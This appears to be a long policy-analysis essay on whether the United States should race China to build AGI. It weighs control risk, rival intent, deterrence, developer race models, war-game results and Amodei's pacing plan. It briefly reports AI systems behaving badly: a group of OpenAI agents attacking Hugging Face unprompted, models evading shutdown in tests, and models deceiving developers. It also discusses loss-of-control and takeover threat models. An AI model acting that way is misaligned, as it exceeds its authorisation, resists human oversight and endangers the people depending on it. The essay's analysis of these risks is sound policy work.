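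All three models assume that both states assess the danger the same way. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 20% and China puts it at 5%, and both think losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. China would build ASI even if the United States held back. The United States would prefer that both hold back, but it expects China to race, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two governments to share information until each knows how the other sees the risk. An agreement would require China's estimate to rise above 10%, however worried the Americans were.

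## What else can reverse the answer

Two governments with the same estimate of how likely they are to keep control of AGI can still have good reason to make opposite choices, because the choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be and what the rival would do. We can see how much these factors matter by holding the control estimate fixed and changing everything else.

### What racing costs and what holding back costs

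Let domination by a rival count as a cost of 1, and let *k* be how many times worse it would be to lose control of AGI. The state's own risk of losing control is *p*, and its rival's is *p′*. The chance that the rival builds AGI if the state holds back is *r*. The average costs are then:

Racing: *p* × *k*

Holding back: *r* × (*p′* × *k* + 1 − *p′*)

A state that races suffers a loss of *k* if it loses control. A state that holds back suffers no loss unless its rival builds AGI. In that case, the state's loss is *k* if the rival loses control, and 1 if the rival keeps control and dominates it.

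In Katzke and Futerman's example, *p* is 10% and *r* is 20%. Suppose China's risk of losing control is also 10%, and count the harm of domination as 1. If losing control is no worse than domination, the expected harm is 0.10 from racing and 0.20 from holding back, so the United States should race. If losing control is three times as bad, the expected harm is 0.30 from racing and 0.24 from holding back, so the United States should hold back, even though its chance of keeping control is still 90%.

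When both states run the same risk of losing control, racing is better as long as *k*, how many times worse a loss of control is than domination, is below [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*]. This threshold is the odds that the rival builds AGI multiplied by the odds of keeping control. The table lists its values, above which holding back is better.

| Chance that the rival builds AGI | Both run a 10% risk | Both run a 30% risk | Both run a 50% risk |
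|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 36 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 95% | 171 | 44 | 19 |
| 100% | Racing is always better | Racing is always better | Racing is always better |

The rival's intentions can matter as much as the control estimate. Raising *r* from 20% to 80% moves the threshold as much as cutting the risk of losing control from 50% to about 6%. If the rival is certain to build AGI and has the same risk of losing control, racing is better whenever that risk is below 100%, as in the philosophy teacher's model.

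The rival's risk of losing control matters only if losing control and domination are not equally bad. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If he is right, China's risk, *p′*, is higher than the American risk, *p*. In the example where losing control is three times as bad as domination, racing becomes the better choice again once China's risk is above 25%. But haste could also make the American risk higher than China's. If China is certain to build AGI at a 10% risk, and an American race would carry a 20% risk, holding back is better when losing control is more than nine times as bad as domination.

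The formula assumes that a state that races will come first, which favors racing. In the example where *k* is 1, racing stops being worthwhile if the racer has more than an 11% chance of losing to China. The formula also leaves out the benefits of winning, and this omission favors holding back. In the example where *k* is 3, racing becomes the better choice if a controlled AGI brings benefits worth more than about a fifteenth of the harm of domination. The examples therefore show which inputs matter, but a government can't rely on them to choose when racing and holding back are almost equally bad.

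### Extinction or lasting subjugation

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about *k*. Arthur Compton's remark that he would prefer Nazi slavery to the risk of ending mankind implies that he thought *k* was enormous. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the remark to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the article comes from an interview.

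According to Buck, Compton would let the bomb project proceed only if the chance of it destroying the world was below three in a million. Suppose he thought Germany had a 50% chance of building a bomb if the United States didn't, and that a German bomb would be just as likely to destroy the world and would otherwise lead to Nazi rule. His limit then implies that extinction would be about 330,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. But Compton and the project's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, kept working on the bomb while they tried to calculate the risk. Even someone with Compton's values can choose to race if the risk is small enough.

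The physicists could settle the question by calculation. Edward Teller and two colleagues found that even a bomb much hotter than they expected couldn't set off a runaway reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theory group, later denied that there had ever been a three-in-a-million chance, saying "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AGI, so a government that shares Compton's values can't use one to show that the risk is below its limit.

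The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, expresses the opposite preference. Taken literally, it puts *k* below 1. If the rival has a 20% chance of building AGI and both states run the same risk, a government should race at any risk up to 33% if it thinks extinction is half as bad as domination, but only up to 2.7% if it thinks extinction is nine times as bad.

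Tegmark's readers argued about whether the disagreement is over values or probabilities. One guessed that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5% to 25% but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% unless someone acts to prevent it. Another replied that people can rule permanently through AI only if they keep control of it. Two people might therefore agree on how likely tyranny is if control holds, and disagree only about whether it will hold. In the formula, too, a rival can dominate others only if it keeps control.

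Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy even for someone who thought tyranny much more likely than extinction. This doesn't follow from the probabilities alone. If tyranny is much more likely than extinction and almost as bad, and building AGI first would prevent it, building is the better gamble. Tegmark avoids this conclusion by arguing that China would also hold back, which makes *r* small.

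The value of *k* depends on both how bad extinction is and what an uncontrolled system would do. If extinction is 20 times as bad as domination, but only half of all losses of control end in extinction and the rest do no lasting harm, *k* is 10. The value also depends on how long domination would last. Aschenbrenner expects it to be permanent, which makes it closer to extinction in badness. Someone who expects the regime to weaken or reform after a century has reason to choose a much higher *k*.

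Katzke and Futerman warn that winning may also lead to subjugation at home. In the example where *k* is 1, an 11% chance that a controlled American AGI would lead to tyranny at home is enough to cancel the advantage of racing, if that tyranny is as bad as Chinese domination.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

The formula assumes that a rival with a controlled AGI would dominate everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, and he thinks even that is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear power.

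Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state with a larger army and economy could usually overpower a smaller one. Now a smaller state with nuclear weapons can destroy some of the invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. The enormous economic growth that AGI might bring would not change this.

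A state could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stopping every one from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the attack harder by adding decoys, choosing routes at random and keeping its command systems off outside networks.

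Missile defense would face similar problems. A country worried about a rival's perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already designed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, to get around missile defenses.

Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AGI could reliably control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can set limits on superintelligence. They compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. To Fearon's complaint that nobody can usefully define something beyond human understanding, they reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but that didn't make biological warfare improbable. These replies show that Fearon could be wrong, but they don't show that a decisive advantage is likely,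 as the case for racing requires.

In the example where *k* is 1, holding back is better than racing if a controlled Chinese AGI has less than a 44% chance of giving China dominance. So a government can be 90% sure of keeping control, fear Chinese dominance as much as extinction, and still have good reason not to race.

Fearon's doubts matter less if China is certain to build AGI. Racing is then still better when both states run the same risk of losing control, but it gains very little. Suppose a controlled Chinese AGI would have only a 10% chance of being decisive, and losing control is nine times as bad as domination. Holding back is better even if racing raises the risk of losing control only from 10% to 12%.

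Accepting Fearon's argument might also reduce *k*, because a system that can't defeat a nuclear power may be less able to destroy humanity. But it should reduce the danger of losing the race more than the danger of losing control. Nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, while an AI with copies on computers around the world might have nothing comparable to lose. It also wouldn't need to conquer territory to kill people. Fearon worries that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, but he says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems acting on their own.

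Bauschard doubts the military advantage for more practical reasons. Amodei warns that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that the leading country would still have to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield. A country might have the best model while its rival uses AI in more factories and vehicles. An American company could also release the best model in September and lose the lead to a Chinese company in October.

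Bauschard thinks leads in particular abilities matter more than an overall lead. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with cyber tools that American systems couldn't detect or counter. He recommends keeping up with China in such areas, which doesn't require an overwhelming lead or a race to superintelligence. Keeping up still has some of the dangers of a race, since a state that matches every Chinese advance will move as fast as China does.

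A false belief in a decisive advantage can still cause a war. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the editors draw this point from Karl Mueller's chapter, which argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Persuading both governments that Fearon is right could therefore make them safer whatever the risk of losing control.

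### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The chance that China builds AGI or ASI if the United States holds back depends partly on what China is trying to do now. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

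American behavior is mixed. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government has since loosened export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either. If the government were convinced that the first to build superintelligence would rule the world, it probably wouldn't let its rival buy the chips to build it.

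The evidence about China mostly concerns its public behavior, which a secret project might not change. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline says China "is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". China can also compete hard in AI without aiming for superintelligence. It might want better factories, drones and consumer products, then reach AGI because the same research leads there. Evidence that China isn't racing for dominance therefore lowers *r* but doesn't bring it close to zero.

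Using the formula requires predicting what China would do if the United States held back, and China's present behavior is only a rough guide to that. American restraint might reassure China, or give it a chance to take the lead. One of Tegmark's readers asked whether there was any reason to think China would stay out of a race if the West did. Tegmark thinks Chinese leaders seem more concerned about extinction than Western ones, but another reader called the evidence for this weak. If Rendall and colleagues are right that the United States could provoke China into racing, an American race might lead China to start the project that was supposed to justify the American one.

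The Manhattan Project shows how wrong such predictions can be. Fear of a German bomb drove the American work, but Nautilus reports that Germany never seriously pursued one, because its scientists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war. The Americans greatly overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb, though they had good reason to worry because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission.

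Any estimate of *r* also needs a time limit. China might have a 20% chance of building ASI within five years of an American pause but a 90% chance within thirty. Better algorithms might eventually put ASI within reach of other countries and private groups too. It is hard to justify a permanent halt using the five-year figure, but easier to justify a five-year pause, especially if researchers could use the time to make control more likely.

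### When the most optimistic actor decides

If several governments or companies could build AGI, *r* is the chance that at least one of them does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why *r* can be high even if most of them think building it is too dangerous. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member acts if it estimates that the net benefit is positive. If the action is harmful, the group avoids it only if no member overestimates the benefit by enough to act.

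Suppose racing is too dangerous, but each actor has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *q* is 20%, the chance rises from 36% with two actors to 67% with five and 89% with ten, even though no actor has become more reckless.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programs could compete with the leading companies, so using 72 in the formula would exaggerate the danger. But the number of serious competitors will grow if AGI becomes cheaper to build.

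Bostrom and colleagues describe a case that involves both kinds of error, about the danger and about the rival. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which helped start the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

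The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the whole group. States often don't, and selfishness makes the problem worse, since a state may race even when it correctly believes that racing is bad for the world. Selfish states also face a version of the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value, and so tends to pay too much. Likewise, the state that races hardest will often be the one that most underestimated the risk of losing control, and it will suffer from that mistake along with everyone else.

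The 67% figure also holds only if the five actors' errors are independent. If all five use the same evidence and reason in the same way, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a race is only 20%. The real figure is probably between the two, because AI developers read much of the same research but also have private test results and different interests.

Experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse by offering less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution to anyone more optimistic than the rest of their group. In one of their examples, an actor who shares the decision with one other should proceed only if the expected benefit is more than about half the size of a typical error in estimating it. With four actors, the expected benefit should exceed the size of that error. A government can follow this advice without trusting its rivals'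 motives, as long as it accepts that their fear is some evidence of danger.

Two online essays object to how people use this theory. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem for every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage the problem even without communicating. But a president who calls the danger a hoax is not managing it in this way. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their case for conformity. Acting alone has sometimes turned out well, but that record is less reassuring for superintelligence, because people may not be able to recover from a single bad outcome.

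The same arithmetic makes agreements harder to reach. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one member can also block an action that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If a pause needs five actors and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is about 33%. An agreement between only the United States and China would be easier to reach, but it would work only while nobody else could build AGI.

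### Estimates that suit the person making them

A government that wants to race has a motive to believe that it can probably keep AGI under control and that its rival is close behind. Being wrong by a factor of two on both estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose the true risk of losing control is 20% for both states, the rival has a 20% chance of building AGI, and the harm is 1 if the rival dominates and 3 if control is lost. The expected harm is then 0.60 from racing and 0.28 from holding back. A government that puts the risk at 10% and the rival's chance at 40% will calculate 0.30 and 0.48 instead, and will race.

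The same people often estimate both the chance of controlling AGI and the seriousness of the foreign threat. AI companies know most about their own systems, and they benefit if officials think the systems are controllable and the foreign threat is serious. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Tegmark goes further and compares claims that AGI will be controllable to the campaigns that once defended tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline.

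Someone who opposes AGI because of its effects on jobs or democracy may also be too quick to believe a high estimate of the risk of losing control that supports their case. An American official who wants China to slow down has a reason to exaggerate that risk to Chinese officials, who will know this and discount what they hear.

### Changing a rival's estimate

A state can change its own best choice by changing what its rival believes. Suppose China thinks AGI has a 5% chance of escaping control, whoever builds it, and that the United States has a 30% chance of building it if China holds back. If China counts domination as a harm of 1 and loss of control as a harm of 3, its expected harm is 0.15 from racing and 0.33 from holding back, so it races. If evidence convinces China that the chance of losing control is 20%, the expected harms become 0.60 and 0.42, and it holds back.

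A change in China's control estimate can reverse the American answer, even if the United States' own estimate was 20% all along. While the United States thinks China has an 80% chance of building AGI, its expected loss is 1.12 if it holds back and 0.60 if it races, so racing is better. If China becomes more worried about losing control and that chance falls to 20%, the expected loss from holding back drops to 0.28, and holding back becomes the better choice.

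China would be most likely to believe evidence that it could check for itself. For example, a laboratory could publish a test in which models evade shutdown, and Chinese researchers could repeat it on their own models. Reports of accidents would be harder to verify, but China would have some reason to believe a government that admits failures by its own companies, because the admission goes against that government's interests. Both sides would have to leave out details that could help the other build more capable systems.

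Sharing a better method for controlling AGI lowers the risk if China builds it anyway, but also makes racing look safer to China. In the example above, a method that cut China's estimate of the risk from 20% back to 5% would make it race again. Rendall and colleagues still favor sharing such methods, partly because doing so would signal that the United States doesn't want a race. Sharing makes sense if China is likely to build AGI in any case, but less so if fear of losing control is the main thing holding it back.

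The two governments may now have a place to exchange such evidence. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Later that month the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks can affect the race even without a treaty if they change either government's estimate of the danger or its prediction of what the other will do. The American estimate may be harder to change, since Trump has dismissed the danger altogether. As long as he puts the risk near zero, racing is still his better choice under the formula, even if he becomes convinced that China probably won't race.

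## Whether racing itself lowers the chance of control

A government's decision whether to race affects its chance of keeping control, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. A country that races may build up a lead and use it for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposes, which would make control more likely. Or its developers may skip safety work for fear of losing, which would make control less likely. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 20% today therefore can't assume the risk will still be 20% once it starts racing.

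### A model of a race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that contains both effects. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

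A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In terms of the previous section, enmity is 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times worse losing control is than being dominated.

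If every team knows the others' capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The second team would do so, because winning gives it almost a 20% chance of success, while losing is worth nothing to it when enmity is 1. If the leader chooses 0.3 instead, the second team can't win even by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6.

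A longer lead therefore makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner claims. But how safely the leader can proceed depends on how much the second team hates losing. An American government that feared extinction far more than Chinese dominance would still have to hurry if China were more willing to risk extinction to avoid losing.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, when capability ranges from 0 to 1. With that range, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability from 0 to 1.

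| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk because they give up more safety to avoid losing. Extra teams usually raise it too, partly because they shorten the leader's lead. The average lead is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

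Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know weighs the danger against an average chance of winning. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it could lose by being too cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports in its title that people who played a race game also took risks when they were behind.

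This seems to count against Kreps's proposal that states publish their test results, but the model assumes that teams already agree on how dangerous AI is and can't make agreements with each other. Real governments disagree about the danger, and they need to know something about each other's projects to verify a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Telling a rival how dangerous AI is may make it more careful, while telling it that the race is close may make it less careful.

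The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that a team can eliminate the risk by being careful enough. If some precautions don't slow teams down, competition does less harm than the model implies.

### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behaved in the game Intelligence Rising. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI that would transform society. The paper draws on the pooled observations of three people who ran 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024.

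Players running companies usually stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so none had a long lead to use for safety work. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they often deceived each other. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

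These results are weak evidence about how often such things would happen in reality. The people who ran the games had helped design them, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43. They designed the game so that companies would race unless governments acted, which built in part of the result. Still, at least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't stop players from neglecting safety, though they might have been more careful if the danger had been real.

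### How large the lead is

Several groups have estimated how far the United States leads China in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports estimates from two research organizations, Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress (IFP), and adds its own adjustment. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the lead from computing power. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

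| Source of the estimate | What it measures | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | When each country's companies publicly release models of similar ability | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, plus the extra time that American companies keep their best models to themselves | About 9 months |
| IFP | The leading companies' computing power, about 16 times greater in the United States | 13 months, about half of which China recovers by learning from American models |
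| Astral Codex Ten | Each country's total computing power, 10 times greater in the United States | 1 to 2 years |
| Stanford AI Index | How well each country's best models perform | 2.7% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Release dates show how far apart the products are, while computing power suggests how far apart they would be if China had to do all the work itself. Converting the 2.7% into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. None of these figures measures how far ahead the United States is in reaching AGI or in using AI for war.

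A national lead is also shared among companies, so the United States can use its lead over China for safety only if both of its leading AI companies slow down. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced work. If Anthropic paused for seven months and OpenAI didn't, the United States would still be ahead of China, but Anthropic would probably be behind OpenAI.

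### What a lead could buy

As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has a 60% chance of controlling its AGI if it rushes, and each month of added care raises that chance by five percentage points. If it is four months ahead and spends the whole lead on safety, the chance rises to 80%. A seven-month lead spent the same way would raise it to 95%, though in practice each extra month would probably help less once developers had fixed the easier problems.

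Spending a lead is also risky, because nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Suppose each month of care adds five percentage points to the chance that the rival finishes first. After four months, the country has an 80% chance of winning and an 80% chance of control if it wins, so its chance of both is 64%, up from 60% at the start. If each month adds ten points instead, the chance of both falls to 48%. A government that considered losing as bad as a disaster would then spend none of its lead.

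How the country got ahead also matters. If it gained four months by skipping four months of equally useful safety work, using the lead for safety work only makes up for what it skipped. A lead that came from more chips or better researchers would help more.

But safety work may be more useful later in the race, when developers can study systems closer to AGI. If each of the four skipped months would have added only two points, the country loses eight points by rushing early and gains 20 by being careful later. Racing could therefore make control more likely, but only if the developer then slows down, which the players in Intelligence Rising seldom seemed willing to do.

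### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei takes a position between racing and stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He argues for changing course because AI now does much more of the work of building its successors, and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei fears that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

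He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
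- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

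Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Some critics object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Both objections are reasons to have someone other than the companies set the pace, but neither shows that the present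 pace is safe.

### Whether the two aims conflict

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. But a lead of seven to nine months is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. He would therefore widen it by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models against theft, and cracking down on unauthorized distillation, or training one model on another's output (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

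ChinaTalk gives a reason to think a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than it seems. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind. Chinese companies learn from American models, buy training data after the price has fallen and use methods that others have already tested. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of this help. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of it. That lead would be enough for a one-year slowdown but not a two-year one.

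The more Amodei's crackdown on distillation succeeds, the less Chinese companies can learn from American models, and the less an American slowdown would hold them back. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data that others can extract from its models by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them.

ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose some of its lead, but not all of it, if it limits computing power or the use of AI in AI research. It thinks delaying the public release of finished models would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. But companies could keep building more capable models during the delay, and a model can escape control before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model, so a later release date wouldn't have prevented the attack.

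The New Indian Express argues that the two aims of Amodei's plan conflict. Using the model by Roussel and colleagues, it places the plan in the world they call Subversion, where the leader pauses while the laggard races. In its reading, the laggard stops only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips won't make it more afraid.

But a longer lead still reduces the danger in that model, even if the laggard keeps racing. In the earlier example, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins 38% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.7%. If the leader were far enough ahead to raise that 88% to 99%, the racing laggard would win about 4% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be below 1%.

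The conflict is more serious at Amodei's third step, because China has little reason to cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst quoted by Global Times, said that leading companies ask rivals to slow down once their lead becomes hard to keep, and predicted that no company would actually slow down. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that a slowdown requires the United States to seriously pursue Chinese restraint.

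A limit on speed would also be hard to verify. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows why this matters for companies as well. In its model, if the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if its rivals do too. But if the companies can't monitor one another properly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Evaluators inside every company could help prevent this by confirming to each that its rivals had slowed down, but Chinese projects have no such evaluators.

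In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also defends his company's wider strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic hopes to push its competitors to be careful by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Amodei thinks this works better for a company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

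The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company following this strategy draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race for better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. In the invented example, a country four months ahead gains 20 points by using up its lead. If racing to get that lead made everyone reach AGI six months sooner, and each of those months would also have added five points, the country would have lost 30 points to gain 20.

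### Faster safety research and shared methods

A short lead might be enough if AI did most of the safety research. If the work would take people four months, AI that could do all of it ten times as fast would finish in about 12 days. But if people had to do half of it themselves, for example because they had to judge the results, the work would take more than two months, however fast the AI was.

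The same AI would also speed up capability research, which may be easier to automate. A developer can test whether a new model writes better code, but can't yet measure whether it has the right goals. If capability research speeds up more than safety research, developers will have solved fewer safety problems by the time they reach AGI. A rule against using AI in AI research would slow both kinds of work, so a government might want to exempt safety research. Inspectors would then have to tell the two apart, even though both involve training models and writing code.

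Developers can also save time by using each other's safety methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a method that halves the speed lost to precautions lets the leader take up to twice the precautions with the same lead. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, sharing it would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. After watching their 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that companies and states are unlikely to contribute equally to safety, but coordinating safety research could be critical.

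Some methods are easier to share with a rival than others. RLHF, a training method based on human ratings, makes a model behave better but also makes it more useful, so a country that shared an improved version would be helping its rival build better products and perhaps weapons. A test that detects when a model is deceiving its developers gives away less, because it reveals a problem in the rival's system without showing how to build a stronger one.

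## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about control

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about whether developers could control one comes from experts' estimates and from how well developers control present systems. The experts disagree enormously, and most of their estimates are for a broader question than the one a government faces when it decides whether to race. The tests and incidents of 2026 are more concrete, but people interpret them in opposite ways.

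### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of the people they contacted. The survey figures quoted earlier from Bengio and from Rendall and colleagues come from this work. Almost all the participants estimated the chance that "high-level machine intelligence", which could do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. Most also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

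| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, is extremely bad in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

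The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people answer 5% and a tenth person answers 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

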